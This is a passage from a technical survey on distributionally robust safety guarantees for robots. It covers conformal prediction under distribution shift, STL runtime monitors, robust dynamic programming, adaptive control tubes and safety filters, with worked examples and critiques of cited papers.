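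In a linear regression test with 10,000 samples, 10% of them corrupted, the ordinary Wasserstein method took 28.9 seconds and had an excess error of 0.352. The combined method took 11.9 seconds and reduced the error to 0.033. Another outlier-resistant Wasserstein method took 1,439 seconds to reach the same error. The combined method used prior information about the mean of the clean data, which an engineer may not have for a new robot.

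## Certifying a failure probability from calibration runs

A Wasserstein certificate depends on how the robot would perform in environments that nobody has sampled. Conformal prediction avoids this difficulty by reducing each run to a single score and building the certificate from the scores. The engineer needs enough recorded runs and, if the distribution may shift, a bound on how far the shift can change the scores, but doesn't need a model of the robot.

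### The guarantee when nothing shifts

Suppose a ground robot follows a planned path, and the nonconformity score of a run is the robot's largest distance from that path. An engineer records $K$ calibration runs under the nominal distribution and wants a margin $C$ such that a new run's score exceeds $C$ with probability at most $\delta$.

If all the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places in the ordered list of old and new scores. It is therefore no larger than the $p$-th smallest calibration score with probability at least $p/(K+1)$. Choosing

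$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

makes this probability at least $1-\delta$. With 2,000 runs and $\delta=20\%$, $C$ is the 1,601st smallest score. If the planned path keeps the robot more than $C$ away from every obstacle, the collision probability is at most 20%. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 runs, and a limit of 0.1% needs 999. With fewer runs, even the largest calibration score is too small to serve as the margin.

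The argument works for any distribution of scores and any way of predicting the robot's motion. A poor predictor makes the margin larger, but the margin is still valid.

The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new runs. With 2,000 calibration runs, the coverage of a given margin is typically within about one percentage point of the target, but with 50 runs it can easily be five points lower. A PAC-Bayes certificate has a separate confidence level for this sampling risk.

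### Raising the quantile to allow for a shift

Suppose that the deployment distribution lies within an f-divergence radius $\rho$ of the nominal one. By the data-processing inequality, the distributions of the scores are then no further apart than $\rho$. If a margin covers a share $\beta$ of the nominal scores, the smallest share it can cover after the shift is

$$g(\beta)=\inf\Big\{z\in[0,1]:\ \beta f\Big(\frac z\beta\Big)+(1-\beta)f\Big(\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\Big)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

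The engineer finds the $\beta$ at which $g(\beta)=1-\delta$ and uses the calibration score at position $\lceil (K+1)\beta\rceil$. Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi developed this method in *Robust Validation*. It reverses the earlier binary KL calculation by starting from the failure rate permitted after the shift and finding the rate permitted before it.

For total variation, $g(\beta)=\beta-\rho$ whenever $\beta$ is at least $\rho$, so the quantile level rises by exactly the radius:

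$$\beta=1-\delta+\rho .$$

If 20% of runs may fail and the radius is 0.142, the margin moves from the 80th percentile of the nominal scores to about the 94th. Only 5.8% of nominal runs may exceed it, because the shift can add at most 14.2 percentage points. With 2,000 runs, the margin is the 1,885th smallest score after the finite-sample correction.

If the radius reaches the permitted failure probability $\delta$, the shift alone could account for all the permitted failures, so the margin is infinite and the certificate is vacuous. The method needs many more runs as the radius approaches $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.2$, the minimum is 17 runs at a radius of 0.142, 99 at 0.19 and 999 at 0.199.

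KL and chi-square always give a level below 100%, but the level may be too high to estimate. This table uses the smallest radii that contain the uniform test distribution in the cylinder example.

| Distance and radius | Quantile level, 20% permitted | Quantile level, 5% permitted |
|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.0819 nats | 92.6% | 99.6% |
| Chi-square, 0.185 | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Total variation, 0.153 | 95.3% | None |

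The KL level for a 5% failure limit requires about 250 calibration runs. With a KL radius of 1 nat, the same limit would require about 25 billion runs.

### Monitoring an aircraft and a robot arm

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) use this method to judge partway through a run whether a robot will meet its specification. They write specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements such as "always stay above 60 feet". A run that satisfies its specification has a positive robustness value, which grows with the margin. For the altitude requirement, this value is the run's lowest altitude minus 60 feet.

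A neural network predicts the rest of the run, and the score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. Subtracting the conformal margin from a new run's predicted robustness gives a lower bound on its actual robustness, and this bound holds in at least $1-\delta$ of runs. If the bound is positive, the monitor clears the run.

This limits the share of all runs that the monitor clears and that then fail, so the failure rate among cleared runs can be higher. If $\delta$ is 20% and the monitor clears only half the runs, up to 40% of the cleared runs could fail.

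#### The F-16 example

The first example is a simulated F-16 that has to stay at or above 60 feet up to time step 105. Zhao and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to the altitude at every step of a single flight. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration flights and 3.5 feet in the test flights. At step 100, the network predicted the remaining five altitudes.

Total variation was estimated by fitting a smooth density to the scores of 1,000 flights from each distribution and integrating half the absolute difference between the two densities. The radius was set to 0.142. In 50 repetitions, each with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights, the margin that allowed for a shift of this radius reached the 80% target, while the ordinary conformal margin didn't. The shift is only added noise, so the example tests the statistics but not the aircraft's response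 to new conditions.

Over 106 independent altitudes, the total variation distance between the two noise distributions is about 0.74, so measuring the shift in whole trajectories instead of scores would have made the certificate vacuous. But measuring it in the scores requires flights from the shifted distribution, which an engineer may not have before deployment, and an estimate of the shift from a finite sample can be too low.

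#### The Franka arm

The second example is a Franka robot arm in NVIDIA's Isaac simulator. The arm picks up a 3 cm box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down elsewhere. The specification has three parts:

- At some point, the box comes within 0.2 m of its target.
- At some point, it comes within 0.9 m of the inspector.
- Whenever it is that close to the inspector, its speed is at most 0.6 m/s.

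In the nominal distribution, both horizontal coordinates of the box's starting position are uniform between 0.40 m and 0.60 m. In the test distribution, both are uniform between 0.41 m and 0.61 m. Zhao and colleagues used 800 of their 1,926 nominal trajectories and 800 of their 934 validation trajectories to estimate total variation. Each of 50 repetitions used 1,500 calibration trajectories and 200 test trajectories, with a coverage target of 80%.

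Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of monitor. The direct monitor bounds the robustness of the whole specification, and its estimated radius was 0.051. The interpretable monitor bounds each requirement at each future time, so it can show which part of the specification is at risk. They tested two versions of the interpretable monitor with a radius of 0.076, and both had coverage above 80%. For the direct monitor, they plot the coverage of the repetitions but don't give an average.

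The interpretable monitor divides each prediction error by the largest error at the same future time in a separate set of nominal runs, and uses the largest of these ratios as the score. An earlier method instead split the permitted failures equally among the future times. With 13 future times, each would have been allowed only 1.5%, less than the estimated shift of 7.6%, so the certificate would have been vacuous.

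All these results exclude failed grasps, because Zhao and colleagues kept only runs in which the arm brought the box to within 0.3 m of its target. The certificate therefore doesn't cover drops caused by the shift.

### The same box under three distances

The change in the box's starting position is simple enough to measure exactly. The training and test positions each fill a square with 20 cm sides, and these squares overlap in a square with 19 cm sides. The total variation distance is $1-(19/20)^2=0.0975$. The KL divergence is infinite because 9.75% of the test positions lie outside the training square. The Wasserstein distance is $\sqrt2$ cm (about 1.4 cm) for every order $p$, because moving every box by the same amount is an optimal transport plan.

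| Shift in each coordinate | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.0975 | infinite | 1.4 cm |
| 2 cm | 0.19 | infinite | 2.8 cm |
| 5 cm | 0.44 | infinite | 7.1 cm |

For the 1 cm shift, total variation is the most useful of the three. It is 0.0975 between the starting positions, and by the data-processing inequality, the arm's grasping and motion cannot make it larger between the scores. Both estimated radii are smaller than this. An engineer who knew how the starting positions would change could therefore have used 0.0975 without recording any shifted runs. The quantile level would be 89.75%, compared with 85.1% for the direct monitor's estimated radius. This argument applies to the full set of runs, and discarding failed grasps could make the remaining distributions differ more.

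The Wasserstein distance is harder to use here because contact between the gripper and the box may rule out a Lipschitz bound on the scores.

Total variation stops being useful for larger shifts. With a permitted failure rate of 20%, the certificate becomes vacuous when the box moves by about 2.1 cm in each coordinate. As with KL, the distance also depends on how widely the training positions were spread. If they had filled a square with 2 cm sides, the same 1 cm shift would have a total variation distance of 0.75.

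### Groups of robots

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitors to groups of robots. It uses spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which adds relations between robots to STL. For example, a specification can require that some robot within two communication links is always inside a given region. The strength of each link depends on the robots' positions, so the monitor can calculate future links from predicted positions.

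Each run still produces one score, however many robots there are, so the quantile calculation doesn't change. But more robots make prediction and computation harder. During a run, the direct monitor evaluates the specification once on the predicted trajectories, while the interpretable monitor needs a separate bound for every requirement, future time and robot.

Their case study simulates drones flying among 14 obstacles, with a reference speed of 6 in the nominal distribution and 5.9 in the test distribution. If only the starting positions are random, the two speeds have no trajectories in common, so the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions is 1, even if the scores are almost identical. As with the F-16, a useful certificate depends on measuring the shift in the scores.

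### Lévy-Prokhorov sets

Some shifts change most runs slightly and a few runs drastically. A slightly rougher floor may add a centimetre to most path errors, while an occasional wheel slip adds half a metre. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe such changes with two numbers. A Lévy-Prokhorov set contains every distribution that can be reached by moving all but a share $\rho$ of the probability by at most a distance $\varepsilon$:

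$$\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(Q,P)}\ \gamma\big(\|E-E'\|>\varepsilon\big)\le\rho .$$

The remaining share $\rho$ of the probability mass may move anywhere, including to outcomes that never occur under $P$. The set reduces to a total variation set when $\varepsilon=0$ and to a $W_\infty$ set when $\rho=0$.

Suppose the set applies directly to the scores. A shifted score can exceed a margin $q$ only if the nominal score already exceeded $q-\varepsilon$ or belonged to the share that moved further than $\varepsilon$. The probability of exceeding $q$ is therefore at most $P(R>q-\varepsilon)+\rho$, where $R$ is the nominal score. To keep this below $\delta$, the engineer uses

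$$q=\text{the }(1-\delta+\rho)\text{ quantile under }P\;+\;\varepsilon .$$

As with total variation, the share $\rho$ raises the quantile level, and the certificate is vacuous if $\rho$ reaches $\delta$. The distance adds directly to the margin. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the resulting margin is the exact worst case.

If the set describes environments instead of scores, $\varepsilon$ has to be multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the score, but $\rho$ stays the same. For $n$ calibration runs, the paper's finite-sample correction adds $(2+\rho-\delta)/n$ to the quantile level. With 1,000 runs, $\delta=10\%$ and $\rho=2\%$, this raises the level from 92% to about 92.2%.

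#### An example in centimetres

Suppose a robot's path errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 cm, and the engineer allows 10% of runs to exceed the margin. A new floor adds 1 cm to the error in 98% of runs. In the other 2%, chosen at random, a wheel slips and adds 50 cm. The following margins assume that the engineer knows the nominal distribution exactly and that each set is just large enough to contain the new distribution.

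| Allowance for the shift | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5 cm |
| Lévy-Prokhorov, 1 cm and 2% | 13.6 cm |
| KL, 0.30 nats | 31 cm |
| 1-Wasserstein, 1.98 cm | 36 cm |
| $W_\infty$, 30.5 cm | 42 cm |
| Total variation, 0.18 | infinite |

The Lévy-Prokhorov margin is 13.6 cm, the 92nd percentile of the nominal errors (12.6 cm) plus 1 cm. This is close to the true 90th percentile on the new floor, 13.5 cm. With no allowance for the shift, 14% of runs on the new floor would exceed the margin.

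The example favours the Lévy-Prokhorov set because the shift has exactly the form the set describes. The set has little advantage when only the frequencies of familiar conditions change. In the cylinder example, it contains the uniform test radii if $\varepsilon$ in metres and $\rho$ add up to 0.153. A distance $\varepsilon$ of 10 cm and a share $\rho$ of 5.3% give a worst-case failure rate of 16%, which is between the earlier figures for $W_\infty$ and total variation and close to the 15% for KL.

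#### The published comparisons

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on image classification. It outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time, so the number of labels replaces the margin's width. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs), they added noise to every pixel and changed 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the labels.

Ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage as the shift grew, while the Lévy-Prokhorov and chi-square methods kept it. The two methods' label sets were about the same size on ImageNet, but the Lévy-Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST.

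This comparison depends partly on the choice of parameters. The chi-square radius was tuned separately for each shift, and the method's coverage was very sensitive to it. A smaller radius might have given smaller sets. For the Lévy-Prokhorov method, $\rho$ was set to the share of changed labels and $\varepsilon$ to twice the noise level. The factor of two was chosen empirically because an estimated Lipschitz constant gave a very loose bound, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the reported coverage.

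The experiments don't include a separate Wasserstein method, although $W_\infty$ is the case with $\rho=0$. Aolaritei and colleagues varied both the distance and the share on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose test images come from new camera locations. Many combinations achieved 90% coverage, and the smallest label sets among them had about 7 of the 182 possible labels. They used the test images to find these combinations, so an engineer would need another way to choose one before deployment.

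### Planning with a generated calibration set

A large allowance for shift can make a robot's margins so wide that it has no safe path. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) reduce the allowance by generating calibration scores for the current conditions. They assume the robot can observe a quantity related to the shift, such as traffic density. A conditional diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples that depend on a given input, learns how prediction errors vary with this quantity.

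At each planning step, the method works as follows:

1. The robot observes the quantity and generates prediction errors for the present conditions.
2. Conformal prediction turns the generated errors into a margin around each moving obstacle.
3. The method widens these margins to allow for the difference between the generated and real errors.
4. A model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short distance ahead, looks for a path outside the margins.

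The ambiguity set therefore surrounds the generated distribution instead of the old calibration data. If the diffusion model is accurate, the radius can be small even when conditions have changed a lot. The safety guarantee holds only if this radius is large enough and the controller finds a path at every step.

#### The driving simulation

Rahaman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. They created ten environments by changing the obstacles' speeds and gradually shifting their destinations sideways. They trained the diffusion model on five environments and held out the other five. The observed quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The generated errors matched the real ones best when the model received the correct average for the environment.

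| Source of the calibration scores | Allowance for remaining shift | Result with a 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed nominal distribution | None | Frequent collisions when the car planned only once |
| Diffusion model | None | Some collisions when the car planned only once |
| Diffusion model | $W_\infty$, estimated from test data | Coverage met the target, with almost no collisions |
| Diffusion model | Calculated from the model's error | Coverage met the target, with almost no collisions |

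Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision rate alone is weak evidence that the margins are valid. The coverage results are more informative and suggest that generated data removed part of the shift, but that the extra allowance was still necessary.

#### Which distance the method bounds

The general theorem allows several distances, including f-divergences and Lévy-Prokhorov sets, but the experiments use $W_\infty$. For scores, using $W_\infty$ means adding the radius to the margin. The calculated allowance, however, is a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance between real and generated errors, used as a $W_\infty$ radius.

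This step doesn't hold in general. If 1% of errors grow by 10 cm and the rest stay the same, the 2-Wasserstein distance can be only 1 cm while the $W_\infty$ distance is 10 cm. Adding 1 cm to the margin wouldn't cover the 10 cm increases.

A Lévy-Prokhorov set gives a valid alternative. By Markov's inequality, if the 2-Wasserstein distance is at most $r$, at most a fraction $(r/\varepsilon)^2$ of the errors need to move further than $\varepsilon$. For a bound of 1 cm, the engineer could add 5 cm to the margin and raise the quantile level by 4 percentage points. The resulting margin is wider than the published one, but it follows from the distance that was actually bounded.

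For conditions with no test data, the method estimates the radius by pooling data from the most similar known conditions, which may not be similar enough. Computation time may also be a problem. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors and planning takes less than 0.5 seconds per step, but the simulated car moves in steps of 0.125 seconds, so real-time use may need faster generation or less frequent replanning.

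## Guarantees for controllers that act over time

The certificates in the previous section apply to complete runs of a given controller. A controller that plans as it moves must also compare the commands available now, which requires the worst-case future cost from every state a command might lead to. The robot's next state depends on its current state and command, so each state-command pair has its own nominal distribution and ambiguity set.

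### The robust Bellman equation

Let $P_{x,u}$ be the nominal distribution of the next state $x'$ when the robot gives command $u$ in state $x$, and let $c(x,u)$ be the cost of that step. Write $V_t(x)$ for the lowest expected cost that a controller can guarantee from step $t$ to the end of the run. Then

$$V_t(x)=\min_u\Big\{c(x,u)+\sup_{Q:\;d(Q,P_{x,u})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\big[V_{t+1}(x')\big]\Big\}.$$

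The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. To certify an existing controller, the engineer replaces the minimum with that controller's command. If entering a failed state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run, and there are no other costs, $V_0$ bounds the probability of failing at any time during the run.

The equation is correct only if the adversary can choose the distribution for each step, state and command independently, an assumption called rectangularity. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui proved in 2005 that the recursion works for rectangular sets, according to Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*.

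Rectangularity can make a certificate much too pessimistic. Suppose a robot slides off a corner in 10% of runs if the floor is slippery, and tips over while turning on the spot in 10% of runs if the floor is grippy. A building with the same floor throughout can cause only one of these problems, so the failure rate is at most 10%. A rectangular adversary can make the floor slippery at the corner and grippy at the turn, which raises the failure rate to 19%.

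Spreading a limited shift over time causes a similar problem. A robot with a 0.05% chance of failing at each step has a 4.9% chance of failing over 100 steps. If the distribution of whole runs shifts by at most 0.1 nats, the failure rate can rise to 17%. But a rectangular set limits the shift at each step separately, regardless of how much of the 0.1 nats the adversary has already used. Since the entire shift might happen at any one step, every step needs a radius of at least 0.1 nats. The adversary can then use the full 0.1 nats at all 100 steps, which raises the bound on the failure rate to 96%.

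If the engineer knows that no single step shifts by more than 0.001 nats, the bound is only 16%. Rectangular sets are therefore reasonable for small errors that can recur at every step, but very conservative for a large error that happens once.

### What each distance does inside the equation

For a KL set, applying the earlier KL dual to $V_{t+1}$ gives the worst expected future cost. If the dual variable is fixed at $\lambda$ instead of optimized, the controller minimizes the step cost plus $\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{x,u}}[e^{V_{t+1}(x')/\lambda}]$, which is the exponential update used in risk-sensitive control. For a small radius $\rho$, the worst expected future cost is approximately the mean future cost plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times its standard deviation, so a KL-robust controller penalizes commands whose future cost varies more.

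KL is again a poor fit for very repeatable robots. If the nominal model is deterministic, its standard deviation is zero and KL allows no shift in the next state. For example, if a heavy payload makes a robot arm stop half a degree short of the angle its deterministic simulator predicts, no finite KL radius covers the error.

| Distance | Worst expected future cost | Effect if the nominal next state is certain |
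|---|---|---|
| KL | Exponential update above | None, at any radius |
| Chi-square | Mean plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations, for small $\rho$ | None, at any radius |
| Total variation | Moves a share $\rho$ of the probability from the cheapest next states to the worst state anywhere | Allows any jump, with probability $\rho$ |
| 1-Wasserstein | Moves next states by $\rho$ on average | Allows nearby next states |

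Total variation also works badly for the arm, but for a different reason. If the arm is always half a degree away from an exact prediction, the total variation distance between the prediction and the outcome is 1, so only a set containing every distribution includes this error. Even a radius of 0.01 lets the adversary send the arm to a failed state with probability 1% at every step, so the bound on the probability of failure over 100 steps is at least 63%.

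A Wasserstein set with a radius of half a degree contains the payload error and excludes frequent large jumps. Its update applies the earlier Wasserstein dual to $V_{t+1}$, so every predicted state needs its own search for the worst state nearby. On a grid of 10,000 states, evaluating the dual at one value of its multiplier takes up to 100 million comparisons at each time step. As before, a Lipschitz constant avoids the search. The update then adds $L_{t+1}\rho$ to the nominal mean, where $L_{t+1}$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V_{t+1}$. These additions accumulate over the run and can be very large near contacts or obstacles.

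### How much data robust learning needs

An engineer usually estimates $P_{x,u}$ from simulator samples, and the choice of distance affects how many are needed. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies problems with $S$ states and $A$ commands, where a simulator can supply samples for any state and command. Costs $t$ steps ahead have weight $\gamma^t$, so the effective horizon is $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The table gives the number of samples needed to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one, omitting constants and logarithms.

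| Set around each transition | Samples needed | Relative to no robustness, for $H=100$ and $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | 1 |
| Total variation | $SAH^2\min(H,1/\rho)/\epsilon^2$ | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | At most $SAH^4(1+\rho)/\epsilon^2$ | At most 110 |

Learning a policy that is robust in total variation can take less data than learning an ordinary one. The adversary can send the robot to the worst state with probability $\rho$ at each step, so what would otherwise happen more than about $1/\rho$ steps ahead hardly affects the result. The lower data requirement comes from the severity of the worst case, so it isn't a good reason to prefer total variation for a robot.

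Shi, Li and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the factor $H^4$ in the chi-square upper bound when the radius is around 1. A chi-square adversary can make rare, harmful transitions much more common, and a learner needs many samples to estimate how rare they are. KL has the same difficulty. In *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022), Shi and Chi give a KL bound on the number of samples that grows in inverse proportion to the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters.

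All these results apply to finite tables of states. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 position and velocity coordinates, and dividing each into ten intervals gives $10^{14}$ states. The formulas are therefore more useful for comparing distances than for planning data collection.

### Training a policy against a Wasserstein adversary

When the table is too large, engineers usually train a neural network policy by gradient steps. Every change to the policy may also change the worst transition distribution, but Hafsi and colleagues show how to avoid differentiating this choice. If only one distribution is worst, the method can hold it fixed and calculate an ordinary policy gradient, because a small change in an optimal choice has no first-order effect on the optimum. If several distributions tie, the gain from a small policy change is the smallest gain under any of them.

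For finite problems, a linear program finds the tied distributions. The resulting training method never makes the worst case worse, and it converges towards policies that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might still be better. In Hafsi and colleagues' finite benchmarks, the method came close to the policies found by exact robust dynamic programming.

For continuous states, the method learns an approximate value function. The resulting policy may be good, but the learned value is not a proven upper bound on cost, so a certificate requires a separate calculation. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, which covers work up to April 2026, lists scalable transport between whole trajectories as an open problem.

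### A controller that limits the shift itself

Robust dynamic programming takes the radius as given, whereas *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) presents a controller that keeps the robot's state distribution within a calculable distance of the nominal one. Feedback stopped a shift in the disturbances from growing in the earlier Lipschitz recursion for state distributions. An L1 adaptive controller also estimates the unmodelled forces and cancels most of their effect.

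Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control*, use the method for robots with linear nominal dynamics. The true state $X$ follows

$$dX=(AX+BU+B\Lambda_\mu)\,dt+(A_\sigma+B\Lambda_\sigma)\,dW,$$

where $U$ is the command and $W$ is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random noise. The engineer knows $A$, $B$ and $A_\sigma$. The unknown functions $\Lambda_\mu$ and $\Lambda_\sigma$ describe an unmodelled push and unmodelled noise, and both may depend on time and the state. Removing them gives the nominal process $\bar X$.

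The command has two parts. Ordinary feedback tracks the planned path, and an adaptive correction works as follows:

1. A predictor calculates the next state from the known model, the command and the current estimate of the unmodelled push.
2. At each sample, the controller compares this prediction with the measured state and updates the estimate.
3. A low-pass filter smooths the estimate, and the controller subtracts the result from the command.

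In Hakobyan and colleagues' experiments, the controller samples the state every millisecond. Without noise, a constant unmodelled acceleration of 1 m/s² makes the predicted velocity wrong by 0.95 mm/s after one sample. The update converts this error into an estimated acceleration of about 0.9 m/s². The filter passes 63% of the estimate to the motors within 20 ms and almost all of it within 100 ms, leaving about 0.1 m/s² for the ordinary feedback to correct.

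#### The assumptions and the tube

The proof requires the unmodelled effects to enter through $B$, so the motors must be able to push directly against them. A wheeled robot's motors can do this against a headwind but not against a sideways slide on ice. The unknown functions must also have finite Lipschitz constants everywhere, which excludes sudden contact forces. The unmodelled noise may grow no faster than the square root of the state's size.

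Under these assumptions, and with stable ordinary feedback, there is a known radius $\rho_x$ for which

$$W_{2p}\big(\text{distribution of }X_t,\ \text{distribution of }\bar X_t\big)\le\rho_x\quad\text{at every time }t.$$

The order $2p$ depends on how many moments of the initial distribution are finite. The Wasserstein balls at successive times together form a tube around the nominal process.

The robot can calculate this radius without samples of its own state distribution, which are hard to get because it observes only one state at each moment while the distribution keeps changing. The engineer still needs numerical limits on the unmodelled forces and noise, but these are usually easier to check than the assumption they replace, which is about the distance between two distributions.

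Gahlawat and colleagues note that earlier versions of L1 adaptive control have flown on a subscale NASA transport aircraft and a Learjet. These flights are evidence that the control method is practical, but they did not test the Wasserstein bound.

### Planning with separate radii for the robot and the obstacles

Hakobyan and colleagues combine the tube with a model predictive controller. The robot's radius $\rho_x$ comes from the adaptive controller, and the obstacles' radius $\rho_z$ comes from samples of their positions. If the obstacles don't react to the robot, the joint distribution of the robot and the obstacles lies within $\rho_x+\rho_z$ of the nominal one.

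The published formula for the obstacle radius appears to omit a root. Suppose an obstacle goes to one of two points 1 m apart with equal probability. With 10,000 observations, the observed share at each point is typically off by half a percentage point, so the 2-Wasserstein error is $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 7 cm. Quadrupling the observations reduces this error to 5 cm, but under the formula it would halve, so an engineer who relied on the formula could choose too small a radius.

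#### Turning the set into a clearance

The planner requires the worst-case collision probability to stay below $\beta$ at each future step. Let $D$ be the distance from the joint state of the robot and obstacle to the nearest collision. As with the cylinders, the adversary moves the closest cases first, so for the 2-Wasserstein distance the requirement is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\,\big|\,\text{closest share }\beta\big]\ge\frac{(\rho_x+\rho_z)^2}{\beta}.$$

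For a combined radius of 4 cm and a limit of 5%, the root-mean-square distance in the closest 5% of cases must be at least 18 cm. The robot and the obstacle can each cover half of the gap between them, so the gap itself must be about 25 cm.

The planner estimates the left-hand side from 40 samples, and the closest 5% of those is only two samples. The theorem assumes the exact average, so the estimate needs a separate allowance for sampling error.

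#### The simulated results

Hakobyan and colleagues simulated a robot following four paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs in each condition. Every condition used the same robust planner, with a collision limit of 5% per step. A collision, a step at which the planner found no solution, or a numerical breakdown counted as a failure.

| Path | Failure rate, no model error | Failure rate, model error without adaptation | Failure rate, model error with adaptation |
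|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Spiral | 2% | 44% | 1% |

The text reports that adaptation eliminated failures on all four paths, but the table shows a 1% failure rate on the spiral. With adaptation, the average tracking cost in successful runs was 7% to 20% higher than with no model error.

These results are strong evidence that adaptation helps in this simulation, but weaker evidence for the Wasserstein certificate, because Hakobyan and colleagues adjusted the radii from their certified values to balance caution and performance. They also didn't compare their planner with one that ignores distribution shift, so the experiment can't show how much the ambiguity set contributed.

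The guarantee covers only the sampling times, and it applies to each one separately. With a limit of 5% per step, the permitted collision probabilities add up to 100% after 20 steps. The guarantee also lacks recursive feasibility, which means finding a safe plan now doesn't ensure that the planner will find another at the next step. If it finds none, the guarantee no longer applies. Hakobyan and colleagues suggest adding a safe final region with its own controller, or a procedure for handling infeasible steps.

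### A safety filter with a backup policy

The safety filter in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* keeps a backup policy ready in case planning fails. A high-performance policy controls the robot for as long as possible, and the filter determines when to switch to the backup. For an aircraft in a canyon, the backup might be to climb above the canyon walls.

The ambiguity set is a $W_\infty$ ball of known radius $b$ around the joint distribution of future noise and uncertain obstacle positions. Let $H$ be the smallest safety margin in a simulated run, including whether the run ends in the backup policy's safe region, and let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant with respect to the noise. A shift moves each noise sequence by at most $b$ and reduces the margin by at most $Lb$. Therefore

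$$\sup_{Q}\,Q(H<0)\le P(H\le Lb).$$

At each decision, the filter simulates many runs for each possible switching time. It counts the runs whose margin is at most $Lb$ and calculates a high-confidence upper limit on the probability of such a run. It then chooses the latest switching time that meets the safety requirement, or keeps the previous one if none does. For example, the failure limit might be 10% and the backup policy itself might fail with probability 5%. With 50 candidate times, 1,000 runs for each and 90% overall confidence, a switching time then meets the requirement if at most about 33 of its runs have a margin of $Lb$ or less.

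The noise can enter the dynamics in any way for which $L$ is finite and known. The guarantee assumes a backup policy that reaches a safe region and stays there with a stated probability. Each certified decision then has a limit on the probability of failure over the indefinite future, but the confidence level applies to each decision separately, so a guarantee for a long run of decisions requires limits that become stricter over time.

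#### The three simulations

A simple vehicle with a minimum speed had to steer around two obstacles from 25 starting positions. The filter kept it safe in 96% of runs, compared with 16% for the original version, which makes no allowance for distribution shift. A Wasserstein planner kept it safe in 28%, but the planner used a linearized model, and runs in which it found no solution counted as unsafe. The filter took 0.02 seconds per decision, and the planner took 7.3 seconds.

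In separate tests, increasing the filter's radius from 0.01 to 0.5 raised the safety rate only from 92% to 96%, a difference of one run, and increased the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds.

In simulations of a racing car with noise based on driving data, the filter increased the share of safe half-laps from 76% to 92%. The filter used a radius of 0.25, but the nominal distribution omitted an error of up to 2 m in the measured track boundary. A $W_\infty$ ball of this radius therefore seems too small to contain the test distribution, so the improvement is experimental evidence rather than a test of the theorem.

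The filter also increased the safety rate of a simulated F-16 in a narrow canyon from 40% to 88%. Six of the 50 flights (12%) still failed, although the failure limit for each decision was 5%. This is consistent with the theorem, because a flight contains many decisions and nobody had formally verified the backup policy. It shows that a limit on each decision is not enough to describe the safety of a whole mission. None of the three tests used hardware.

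### Penalizing unreliable simulation

Simulator errors are often small in some situations and large in others. A four-legged robot may walk as simulated on flat ground but behave very differently after a stumble. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the allowance for shift vary with the state and command instead of using one radius everywhere.

Their method extends domain randomization, which trains a policy in many simulators with randomly chosen physical parameters, such as mass and friction. The policy must keep its expected discounted safety cost below a budget. Write $C_\xi$ for this cost in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. The real cost satisfies

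$$C_{\text{real}}\le\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[C_\xi+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\,W_1\big(P^\xi_{x,u},P^{\text{real}}_{x,u}\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the future cost and the inner average covers the states and commands that the policy visits in simulation. This is the Lipschitz bound applied at every step, with the discounted errors added up over the run. With $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is $99L$. If the future cost changes by 1 per metre, a 1 mm error at every step can therefore add about 0.1 to the total.

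If training adds the largest possible value of this error term to each step's safety cost, a policy that stays within the budget in simulation also does so in reality. The policy can reduce this penalty by avoiding situations that the simulators model badly. With a fixed radius, the penalty would be as large in ordinary walking as after a stumble.

#### Estimating the penalty without the real robot

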